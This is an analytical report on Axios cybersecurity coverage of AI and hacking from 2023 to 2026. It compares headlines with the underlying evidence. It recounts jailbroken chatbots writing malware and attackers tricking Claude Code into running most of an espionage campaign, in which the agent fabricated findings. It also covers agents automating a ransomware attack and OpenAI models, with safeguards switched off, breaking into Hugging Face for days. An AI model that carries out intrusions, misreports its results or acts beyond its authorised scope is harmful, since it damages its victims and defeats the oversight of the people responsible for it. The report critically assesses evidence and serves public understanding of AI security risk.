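# Sam Sabin's reporting on AI and hacking at Axios, 2023 to 2026: hype and demonstrated threat

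## 2023 to early 2025: chatbots as a way for hackers to work faster

Sam Sabin covers cybersecurity for Axios, a US news organisation, and writes its weekly newsletter Future of Cybersecurity (Axios, *Sam Sabin*). She came from Politico, where she wrote the newsletter Morning Cyber. Roush (2022) reported in *Axios hires Politico’s Sabin to cover cybersecurity* that Axios hired her to relaunch its own cybersecurity newsletter, Codebook.

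The new *Axios Codebook* went out on Tuesdays and Fridays from 16 August 2022. In it, Sabin (2022) told readers that she wanted to make cybersecurity approachable for people outside the industry. Sabin (2025), in *Axios Codebook*, announced the last edition on 28 February 2025. Its weekly replacement, *Axios Future of Cybersecurity*, began four days later and was written mainly for executives and government officials. In it, Sabin (2025) listed AI-driven threats among the problems she planned to cover.

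Axios had by then been writing about AI and hacking for more than two years. Its early stories present ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, mostly as a time-saver for people who already knew how to attack computers. Later stories describe AI systems that do much of the attacking, which is a very different claim and needs different evidence.

### How an Axios story is built

Axios uses a house format called Smart Brevity, with short paragraphs and bullet points, many of them opening with a bold label. *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* explains the labels. It is a guide from Axios HQ, the arm of the company that markets the format to other organisations. "Why it matters" gives the context a reader needs, and "Yes, but" qualifies a point or introduces a counterpoint. Sabin also uses "Reality check", usually for facts that count against the hype, and "Threat level",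 for how dangerous something currently is.

Axios articles always open with the news and "Why it matters", according to Axios HQ's *Smart Brevity*, which puts the average reading time at 26 seconds. The first screen holds a headline, an image and two paragraphs, according to the trade site Journalism.co.uk's *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity*. Caveats therefore tend to sit lower down, under labels such as "Yes, but", and readers who stop early get the claim without its limits. Judging the coverage by its headlines alone would be unfair to Axios, but we can't assume that every reader reached the caveats.

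### Two framings and four kinds of evidence

In the *speed framing*, AI lets hackers do familiar things faster, more cheaply or at larger scale. In the *autonomy framing*, AI agents carry out steps of an attack with little human direction. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools. Supporting a speed claim requires comparing the work with and without AI, while supporting an autonomy claim requires a record of what the model did on its own.

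These stories contain four kinds of evidence: laboratory tests, forecasts, company reports of misuse, and confirmed incidents. In a laboratory test, researchers give a model a task they chose. A forecast is an opinion about what comes next, even when it is well informed. A company's report of misuse is based on what its staff saw in customer accounts or on criminal forums, and outsiders can rarely check it. A confirmed incident is an actual break-in, with evidence of what the AI contributed.

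In this report, a *demonstrated threat* is a confirmed incident in which someone used AI against real systems. *Hype* is a claim stronger than the evidence offered for it, so a laboratory test that a reporter describes as one is not hype. Many of the people supplying the evidence work for vendors, which are companies that sell security products or AI models and gain from how the public sees the danger.

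The stories below are a selection, so they can show what particular claims were based on but not how often Axios made each kind. Sabin did not write everything Axios published on the subject, or even every edition of its Codebook newsletter. Her editors wrote the 21 February 2025 edition while she was on vacation. Newsletter editions she wrote are credited to her below, and website stories whose authorship is less clear are credited to Axios.

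### The first ChatGPT stories

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Axios' *Hackers could get help from the new AI chatbot* reported that Check Point Research, part of a security vendor, had used the chatbot to write a phishing email that its staff thought plausible. Phishing emails are deceptive messages meant to make someone reveal a password, click a harmful link or send money. Researchers at Abnormal Security, which sells email protection, obtained another. Other security researchers got ChatGPT to write malicious code, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop any of them.

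Axios concluded from this that ChatGPT "speeds up the process for hackers by giving them a launching pad". The researchers had shown that the chatbot could produce usable drafts, but nobody had timed the work, so the saving in time was an inference, though a fairly safe one. Under "Yes, but", Axios added that users still needed a basic knowledge of coding and of launching attacks to tell what the chatbot had got right. Some researchers spotted errors in its code and had to prompt it repeatedly to fix them, which a user without that knowledge presumably could not have done.

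The earlier headline said "could", but *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023), published by Axios on 10 January, reported observed misuse. Malware is software built to do harm. In December, Check Point had found three cases of hackers discussing ChatGPT on criminal forums, including one who said it had helped him finish a script. The tools were basic and designed to steal or encrypt data. Check Point thought the encryption tool could become ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, if someone fixed a few minor problems. The headline was accurate, but Check Point's evidence consisted of forum posts and sample code that had not been linked to any victim.

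By May the tone had reversed. Axios' *Cybercriminals won't become AI experts overnight* (2023) called the likelihood of criminals investing in AI any time soon "vastly overblown". It argued that criminals look for quick and simple ways to make money, that stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still worked, and that getting real value from AI took money and expertise most criminals lacked. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that AI might help hackers build things faster but would not give them anything "totally novel".

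This time the headline was sceptical and the warning appeared under "Yes, but". There, Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, predicted that within a year there would be examples of attackers using AI successfully. Both views were forecasts. Later research favours the sceptics on ordinary criminals. Researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed a collection of 100 million posts from underground forums and found that criminals had struggled to adopt AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Forum posts are a poor guide to government hackers, who have more money and less reason to post there.

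### IBM's two laboratory tests

The best evidence in 2023 that chatbots help hackers work faster came from an experiment. Sabin led Axios' Codebook with it on 24 October, under the headline "ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good". A team at IBM sent simulated phishing emails to roughly 1,600 employees of a global health care company. Half received an email written by IBM specialists who do this work for a living, and half received one the team had ChatGPT write. The team compared how many people in each half clicked the link.

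| | Human-written email | ChatGPT-written email |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | about 800 | about 800 |
| Share who clicked | 14% | 11% |
| Approximate clicks | 112 | 88 |
| Time to write | 16 hours | 5 minutes |

ChatGPT's email took about 1/192 of the 16 hours spent on the other email and was somewhat less effective. Per minute of writing time, it still got about 150 times as many clicks. The click rates differed by three percentage points. With 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about six points, so it may be due to chance.

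The ratio of 192 needs more care than Sabin gave it. IBM said in its account of the test that the team had arrived at its prompts through systematic experimentation and refinement, and the five minutes do not seem to include that work. The tasks also differed. IBM's specialists spent part of their 16 hours researching the company, and built their email around a recently launched employee wellness programme they had found. ChatGPT's email relied on general worries about careers. A criminal who sends one generic message to a million addresses already spends almost no time per victim on writing. AI would save much more time on tailored emails, but ChatGPT had not done the tailoring in this test.

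The test provides very little evidence about skill, because no beginner took part. Stephanie Carruthers, who led it, had nearly ten years of experience in this kind of deception. Sabin rightly concluded that ChatGPT would probably only speed up the work of experienced hackers, since users still needed background knowledge to get good results from it. Carruthers found the AI-written email "cold and robotic".

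The test is even weaker evidence about real attacks. It compared two emails at a single company. Two more companies had agreed to take part but dropped out, after seeing ChatGPT's email according to Sabin, or after reading both emails according to IBM. Sabin also left out that employees reported the AI-written email as suspicious more often than the human-written one, though they reported 52% of the human-written emails too, according to SecurityWeek. Her most important point about the threat came at the end of her item, under "Threat level". IBM had not seen wide use of generative AI in current phishing campaigns, although criminals were already selling AI tools to one another.

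Axios listed the edition as 1,558 words and a six-minute read, a pace of a little over 110 words in 26 seconds. A reader who spent 26 seconds on the item would have stopped at about the sentence that introduces the experiment, before learning that the human email had done better.

Sabin had covered another IBM test that summer. Axios' Codebook of 8 August 2023 opened with "IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT to hack", a story IBM had shared with Axios first. The researchers had manipulated several chatbots into writing malicious code and giving bad security advice. Chenta Lee of IBM told her that this took English and some background on how the models are trained. That seems to conflict with the January story's warning that users needed to know how to code, but both may be true, because someone can get a model to write malicious code without knowing whether it works. Despite the headline,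 nobody in the test hacked anything. Sabin noted that some models resisted, and that attackers would find it "quite the feat" to manipulate a chatbot this way and then deploy it against the public.

### State hackers in the account logs

Forecasts for 2024 were modest. In Axios' *Hackers expected to double down on trusted tactics in 2024* (2024), Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to keep using their 2023 methods, with help from generative AI. The article mentioned AI only there, in passing. Luke McNamara of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, said major changes in hacking do not come every year, or even every couple of years.

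In February, Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* reported findings by Microsoft and OpenAI about hackers connected to the Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian governments. Officials had long warned that chatbots could speed up attacks, Axios wrote, and "now that reality is here". Axios had covered observed misuse a year earlier, in Check Point's forum posts, but the new evidence was better because it concerned far more capable attackers and OpenAI could identify their accounts on its own service.

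OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five groups that had mostly used the company's models for mundane work: looking up public information, translating text, finding coding errors and running basic coding tasks. Forest Blizzard, a Russian group, researched satellite communications and radar. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on Asia-Pacific defence and drafted text that could be used in phishing. Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group, sought help with scripts and with how malware might avoid detection. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and debugged code, while Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and collected public information about intelligence agencies.

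Axios's opening sentence went a little further than OpenAI's findings, saying that hackers from all four countries used chatbots to write phishing emails and study targets. OpenAI attributed phishing material to three of the five groups, with a "likely" or a "could" each time, and the Russian group was not among them. Axios also left out OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already get from tools without AI. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the list of tasks supports it.

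Axios put its "Yes, but" caveat early this time, under the story's third label. It reported that neither company had seen a language model carry out an attack on its own, and added that an AI-enabled cyber war "probably won't be here anytime soon". Axios thus described AI as a way for hackers to work faster and explicitly rejected the idea that it was attacking autonomously. Even the claim about speed was unmeasured, because account logs show what the hackers asked for, not how many hours they saved. OpenAI also did not name a victim. Joyce's forecast from the previous spring had come half true, since there were examples of hackers using AI but no examples of success.

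It is also unclear how many state hacking groups used chatbots. Microsoft was tracking 160 at the time, and OpenAI described five of them. Others may have used chatbots that neither company could monitor.

A year later, little had changed. The news roundup in Axios' Codebook of 31 January 2025 had one line on Google research that found Chinese and Iranian hackers using the company's Gemini model and other AI to bolster their attacks. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described the earlier misuse as a matter of "productivity gains".

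### Early talk of autonomy

Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (April 2024) was an exception because it focused on AI hacking autonomously, based on a university experiment. Four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested whether ten language-model agents could produce exploits, which are working methods of using software flaws to break in, for 15 known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 succeeded with 13 of the 15 (87%), sometimes following nearly 50 steps. The other models succeeded with none.

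This was better evidence of autonomy than anything Axios had reported before, because the agent took the steps itself. However, GPT-4 relied heavily on the published description of each flaw. ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* pointed out that without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15. Axios mentioned that GPT-4 had used the public data but left out the 7%, so its readers couldn't see how much worse the agent was at finding its own way in than at exploiting a flaw someone else had described. The 87% was still worrying for defenders, because many organisations take weeks to repair flaws after the descriptions come out.

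The story had no "Yes, but" or "Reality check" label. The closest it came to a caveat was a comment from Daniel Kang, one of the scientists, under the label "The intrigue". He told Axios that many people had read the work as a strong statement about what agents could do today, but that the team was trying to show "the trends and capabilities". That is a fair defence of the research, and it fits the headline, in which the models only "inch closer".

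Sabin returned to the theme in the first Future of Cybersecurity, on 4 March 2025. Mitre, a US research lab, had found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek correctly answered more than 90% of a set of questions about offensive hacking. Mitre's researchers took this result and a simulated attack as a sign that language models were turning from assistants into "increasingly autonomous" threats. The exam result is weak support for that conclusion, but the simulation is more relevant because the model changed its plans as it went along. Sabin's "Reality check" was that the model had needed 31 minutes for its tasks, much longer than an OpenAI model, and that real-time use remained "super limited".

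Ten days later Axios published *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025). Axios' AI+ newsletter of 14 March 2025 says the story came from Future of Cybersecurity, which makes it Sabin's. She opened by stating as fact that hackers already had the AI tools to create "adaptable, destructive malware" and were holding back only because phishing, scams and ransomware still paid. She cited no test or incident in support, only conversations with security executives at a conference in Las Vegas, one of whom said that attackers were holding back. That theory is hard to disprove, because an attacker who is holding AI malware in reserve looks like one who has none.

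This is the clearest case of hype in the period, and Sabin supplied most of the correction herself. She wrote that experts were split on how soon such attacks would come, and that startups selling AI security tools "have an interest in hyping potential threats". Mandiant's staff are called in after break-ins, so they would be among the first to see an autonomous attack, but she reported that they had yet to respond to one. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told her he was not worried about any of it at that point. The company had mostly seen attackers use AI to write phishing emails and research their targets, much as OpenAI and Microsoft had reported thirteen months earlier.

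## 2025 to March 2026: from faster hackers to attacks run by AI agents

In March 2025 Sabin's sources expected autonomous attacks but had not yet seen one. Axios's coverage over the next eight months consisted mostly of forecasts, many of them from people who sell security products or invest in them. In November, after an AI company published a report about its own product, the tone changed and Axios announced that the age of AI-powered cyberattacks had arrived.

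### Forecasts over the summer

On 6 June, Axios' *AI is upending cybersecurity* (2025) said that autonomous cyberattacks were "on the table" and that companies would have to make faster, riskier security decisions to defend against them. The main sources were Morgan Kyauk of the venture capital firm NightDragon and Kyle Hanslovan, chief executive of the security company Huntress. Both said AI was changing too fast for long-term plans, but neither described an autonomous attack. The story's figures weren't about autonomous attacks either. For example, according to Palo Alto Networks, about 14% of data-loss incidents so far that year involved employees accidentally giving sensitive information to an outside AI tool.

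Much of the story was about attacks on AI agents, such as tricking a company's own agent into leaking documents, which is a different problem from attacks by agents. Under "Reality check", Hanslovan argued for even more urgency. The caveat came instead under "Yes, but", where John Flynn, vice president of security at Google DeepMind, said that much of AI security just extended known practices.

Sabin wrote a better story in August, after a week at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. It appeared on Axios's website as *Cybersecurity's dual AI reality* (2025) and in Sabin's newsletter of 12 August as *A tale of two generative AI futures* (2025). Slashdot, a technology news site, ran excerpts as *AI Is Reshaping Hacking. No One Agrees How Fast*.

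Sabin described one camp that thought defenders still had the advantage, because criminals lacked the money and computing power to build AI tools and because language models were not very good at attacking. The other camp thought criminals were already using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's monitoring, to scan for vulnerable devices, find unknown flaws and write malware. She cited no incident for either view. She found that the camps disagreed mainly over how much the models would improve in the next year, which nobody could settle in August.

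She gave two limits on what AI could do, the first of which was judgment. For example, she said models were poor at recognising when someone was abusing a legitimate tool. This example is odd because spotting abuse is a defender's job, so it is at least as much a limit on AI defences as on AI attacks.

The second limit was cost. Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, one of the sceptics of 2023, pointed out that anyone running a series of agents has to pay the cloud bills. But Shane Caldwell of Dreadnode, a company that tests clients' systems with AI, told Sabin that many attackers could now run capable models on their own machines. Sikorski also predicted that hackers would break in and then use the victim's own AI agents, presumably at the victim's expense.

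Some evidence of AI's hacking ability came that month from student competitions. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had been entering Claude in them, and it beat nearly all of its human rivals with minimal help, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI model makes its hacker debut* (2025). The competitions were basic, and nobody was defending a real network.

The forecasts became more specific in September. Sabin reported in Axios' *Bulking up the security industry for an AI-powered age* (2025) that Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia was warning that an untraceable attack run entirely by an AI agent was only months away. John Watters, a former Mandiant executive, agreed, and expected the attack to exploit a flaw unique to its victim. Under "Reality check", Sabin noted that Watters now ran iCounter, a startup building products against that threat, and was "not exactly a neutral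 observer". When she quoted him in August, she gave his job title but not this caveat.

### A counterweight, then a time bomb

Two weeks later Sabin published the most sceptical story of the period, Axios' *Cybersecurity 101 still applies in the AI world* (2025). She wrote that attackers mostly used AI "just to amplify existing tactics", such as studying their victims, drafting phishing messages and producing malware. In September 2025, far more evidence supported this speed framing than the autonomy framing.

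Her examples were real security failures. Hackers had stolen login tokens for Drift, an AI agent sold by Salesloft, and used them to get into other systems. Researchers had found that the administrator's password for McDonald's AI hiring bot was still "123456". Basic measures that companies already pay for, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, protect against such failures. But both examples are about protecting AI products, so they are weaker evidence of how well basic measures would work against an attack run by AI. Under "Yes, but", Sabin added that researchers had already used language models to create ransomware that could fully automate an attack.

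By contrast, in a special weekend edition on 25 October, *AI-powered cyberattacks are coming*, Sabin (2025) wrote in her own voice that US companies faced "a ticking time bomb", with hackers "on the verge of launching fully automated cyberattacks" that could stop factories, knock hospitals offline or control power grids. She based this on a forecast by Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud and now a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, who said such attacks were definitely coming and wondered only whether they would take three, six or 12 months.

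The edition cited Microsoft's finding that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for emails written without AI. That is a big change from IBM's 2023 test, in which the human-written email did slightly better, but it measures only how persuasive the emails were. The edition also cited a survey by Deep Instinct, which sells AI-based security. Half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. This figure is hard to interpret, because a victim often can't tell whether AI helped to write an email or a piece of malware.

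Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that Chinese hackers were using AI as "a buddy", which sounds like an assistant. The edition had no "Yes, but" or "Reality check" section. It ended by arguing for optimism because defenders' AI might win, but that gives no reason to doubt the forecast.

### What Anthropic reported

Hackers had already come close to what Sabin was forecasting. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The attackers tricked Claude into taking part. Their targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, more than a month before Sabin's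 October edition, and made it public on 13 November.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the humans did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and picked out valuable systems | Approved the move to breaking in |
| Breaking in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits | Reviewed the findings before Claude used an exploit |
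| Spreading through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Authorised their use, and access to especially sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary, posted under the same title.

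Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, while the summary applies it to the whole campaign. Either way, the figure is little guide to who was in control, because the humans, though they did a small part of the work, chose the victims and decided each time whether to go further.

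Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions" out of roughly 30 attempts. The rest either failed or had no success that Anthropic could verify. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Even so, this was much stronger evidence than anything Axios had reported before. The account logs from early 2024 showed hackers asking a chatbot for help, whereas Anthropic had a record of the model carrying out steps of real break-ins, the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of autonomy. If Anthropic's account is right, this was a demonstrated threat. But the company named no victims, so readers had to rely on its account.

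### "Fully automated"

That week, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported that Anthropic had uncovered "what it says is" the first documented case of "a fully automated cyberattack". This attributes a stronger claim to Anthropic than it made. Anthropic's report called the attack "largely executed without human intervention", its summary said "without substantial human intervention", and both said that obstacles to full autonomy remained.

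Axios did give the 80% to 90% figure further down in the story, and it defined a fully autonomous attack as one in which agents carry out an entire operation "with minimal human input". Anthropic's account nearly fits that definition. But the definition came several paragraphs after the phrase, and most people would take "fully autonomous" to mean with no human input at all.

Worse, Axios asked readers in the story's second paragraph to imagine Chinese spies tampering with a US water system in a few clicks, and declared that this future was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic had reported spying, not sabotage, and had not listed water utilities among the targets. The paragraph was therefore hype, even though it drew on a real incident. In its "Reality check", Axios said that Chinese hackers had kept access to US infrastructure for years without AI, which is useful context but doesn't address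 the limits of Anthropic's evidence. Axios also didn't mention that Claude had made up results, which is the best reason to doubt that the attack could have run without people.

A month later, under "Reality check" in Axios' *Unlocking the inevitable autonomous cyber world* (2025), Sabin wrote, "Fully autonomous AI cyberattacks remain out of reach." She said that attacks, even the one Anthropic had reported, still needed specialised tools, human operators or a way around the model's safeguards.

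### Test scores in December

Sabin nevertheless opened that edition, from 16 December, by claiming that AI models carrying out attacks entirely on their own "now looks unavoidable". This is a forecast, so it is compatible with the other statement, which describes the present. She based it on recent academic studies and industry warnings, chiefly a Stanford experiment and a warning from OpenAI.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually realistic experiment. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, a system they had built. ARTEMIS splits the work among several copies of a language model and checks their findings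 before submitting them. The researchers judged it on its first ten hours, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend.

Each finding earned points for severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. Here are the best human and four of the AI entries, ranked among the 15 participants that found anything:

| Participant | Rank | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
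| Best human | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, using several companies' models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, using only OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, an existing research agent, using GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Sabin correctly reported that an agent, ARTEMIS, had beaten nine of the ten humans. She didn't mention that this was the better of its two versions, or that the existing agents did badly. Two of them refused the task and a third stalled, so those three found nothing. ARTEMIS's second place also depended partly on the scoring. Two humans each found 13 valid flaws, against its nine, yet one of them finished fourth.

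ARTEMIS had trouble with anything that required clicking through a graphical interface. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten humans found that way. But it broke into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers would not load the page.

The test provides little evidence about whether ARTEMIS could get past defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Everyone also started with a student-level account on the network. Lin and colleagues, whose funding included a gift from OpenAI, acknowledge that ten people are too few for a proper statistical comparison.

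The paper's cost figures are relevant to the August argument about cloud bills. The version that placed second cost $944 for a 16-hour run, or $59 an hour. The abstract compares $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the version that placed seventh. A government could easily afford either rate, and most criminal gangs could afford it too.

OpenAI based its warning on much more artificial tests called capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on these in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company said it was therefore planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level of capability. A model at that level could, for example, produce working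 exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

Axios had the story first and changed "could" to "likely" in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The article included an important caveat from Fouad Matin of OpenAI, who said the brute-force attacks that longer-running models made possible would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. Sabin left his comment out when she repeated the warning six days later.

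A jump from 27% to 76% in three months is large, but the Stanford results suggest caution about what such scores predict. On one standard set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the real network, GPT-5 finished seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. How well an agent attacks a large network evidently depends a lot on the software built around the model, and these scores barely measure its effect.

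No criminals or spies took part in either set of tests. A week later, Sabin described what attackers themselves were doing in Axios' *The year AI turbocharged hackers* (2025). She returned to her earlier emphasis on speed, writing that AI had not created new hackers in 2025 but had made existing ones "faster, cheaper and harder to stop". Her examples included North Korean workers using AI to pass remote job interviews under stolen identities, Russian operators using it to write and modify malware, and the espionage campaign Anthropic had reported. Under "Yes, but" she noted that all of these still needed a human operator. She also wrote that the barrier to launching an attack had fallen dramatically, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that AI had created no new hackers.

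### Imagining the catastrophe

At the start of 2026, Sabin's headlines again presented AI as autonomous. Axios' *The autonomous world is here. No one is ready* (2026), published on 3 February, covered Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In a few days, 1.5 million agents had joined. In her "Reality check", Sabin wrote that humans had created the agents and were still directing them. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents. In the same edition, she asked readers to describe the first major AI-enabled cyberattack in three sentences or fewer.

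She published a selection of their answers on 24 February in Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026), along with interviews with seven former senior officials and security experts. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, described an attack equivalent to "several nuclear bombs" that could also disable backup systems. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, worried that a group without government backing would lose control of its agents, which might then hit water or food supplies. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, thought it "a very small step" from the attack Anthropic had reported to one that took hospitals offline. Mandia expected attackers to hit a few specific targets or a single industry, because they would not waste their best weapons on everyone.

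Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, disagreed with the premise. She expected a "quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy", with attackers manipulating the information that companies' AI systems rely on. Her view fits the evidence up to then better than Panetta's, because the attackers in the campaign Anthropic described mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools.

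Sabin marked most of this as conjecture. She quoted the scenarios from named sources, called them worries and predictions, and wrote that few people had any idea what such an attack would look like. But the headline used "will", and she had asked everyone what the attack would look like, which assumes there will be one. The edition had no "Yes, but" or "Reality check".

She also said less than usual about her sources' interests. Of the 14 reader predictions she printed, 12 came from people at companies that sell security products or services. She named their employers but gave no warning like the one about Watters in September. She introduced Mandia only as the founder of Mandiant, although her newsletter had reported in December that he had started a company to prepare defenders for AI hacking.

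Two days later she sent a short follow-up, Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), which did mention Mandia's new company. It opened by saying that the experts "agree on one thing", that a major AI-enabled attack was coming. On Tuesday she had written that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was more definitive about this than the others. The follow-up attributed his certainty to all of them, and she offered no new evidence for the change.

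The best evidence in the 24 February edition was one line in Sabin's news roundup. Amazon's security researchers had found a Russian-speaking group using AI to plan, manage and carry out successful attacks on more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks.

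## April to December 2026: AI agents break into real systems

Between April and December 2026, much more of the evidence came from real break-ins, and it supported a combination of the speed and autonomy framings. AI agents carried out long stretches of an attack with little direction, but they mostly did ordinary hacking, faster and against more targets.

### The first users of Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber

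On 21 April, Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* reported early users' views of two models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. The users said the models were an advance in speed, scale and turning software flaws into working exploits, but did not think the models could hack in entirely new ways.

These users were companies with commercial interests. Cisco and Zscaler were scanning their own systems with the models and planned to build them into products for customers. Semgrep and Socket had received grants from OpenAI to evaluate its model. This gave them a reason to exaggerate, so their modest claims about new kinds of hacking are fairly credible. Their claims about speed are harder to judge. For example, Socket reported that OpenAI's model had identified a malicious piece of software in six seconds, but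 detecting malware is a defender's task, and Axios gave no human time for comparison.

The most alarming quotation came from Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, who said it was "game over" when attackers moved at machine speed and defenders at human speed. Axios later corrected the story to say that Rubin was drawing on conversations with industry peers, not on his own use of Mythos.

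The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provided better evidence. Mythos completed 73% of the institute's expert-level security tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack, from studying the network to taking it over, though only in some runs. This was a laboratory result, but it was evidence that Mythos could work autonomously as well as quickly.

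Axios noted that some of the institute's tests used a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), more than many attackers could afford. Access was another barrier, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source and Chinese developers to match Mythos's hacking abilities within six to 12 months.

### Cheaper crime and the records it left

By 14 July, researchers thought the barriers to AI-powered cybercrime were starting to fall, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. Open-weight models were catching up with leading American companies' models. Underground markets were selling AI hacking services and models without working safeguards. Hackers were also growing more comfortable adding AI to their existing routines. Sixteen months earlier, Sabin's "time bomb" story had said that hackers were holding back on AI because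 the old methods still paid.

The first of these trends had had little practical effect so far. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models took more expertise and computing power to run.

The story's main case was an attack called JadePuffer. According to the security company Sysdig, a single hacker had used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including writing the exploit, stealing data and negotiating with the victim. The agent rewrote its exploit code once in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of Sysdig concluded that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same.

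Walton was less impressed, because the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. If the address was invented, the victim could not have paid. JadePuffer is therefore good evidence that an agent can do damage, but weak evidence that a beginner can use one to run a profitable ransomware business. Axios reported Walton's doubts under "Reality check".

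Three weeks later, on 4 August, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* described records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, had studied the prompts hackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. They found hackers writing malware, looking for vulnerabilities and, in one case, building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency users. The hackers often got past the models' safeguards with little effort.

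Records like these are much stronger evidence than forecasts that an attack is three or 12 months away, because they show what hackers asked for and what they got back, including the failures. The hackers wrote these prompts for their own use, so they had no reason to exaggerate for a reporter or a customer. The records also covered several companies' products, so readers did not have to rely on one AI company's account of its own service, as they had with OpenAI's report in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025.

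But the sample was skewed towards hackers careless enough to expose their files. Cisco also sells security products, and its researcher Nick Biasini used the findings to urge companies to build their own protections.

Judging by the logs, skilled hackers could use AI to automate the search for unknown flaws, while novices could build tools but struggled to get any further. One exception was a French-speaking hacker whom Cisco took to be a novice or intermediate programmer. He used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into a system that scanned 9,180 machines and took real victims' login details and source code from 54 of them. That is only 0.6%, but scanning takes little effort.

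### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for testing. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 22 July 2026) reported that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as capable models spread.

Six days later, the Axios story *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* called the hack accidental and compared it to the sophisticated, multistep attacks that experts had been predicting for years. Its two most striking details came from other news organisations' anonymous sources. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agent's hacking had gone on for days, and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Bloomberg's sources said the models had carried out in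 hours an attack that would have taken a human weeks.

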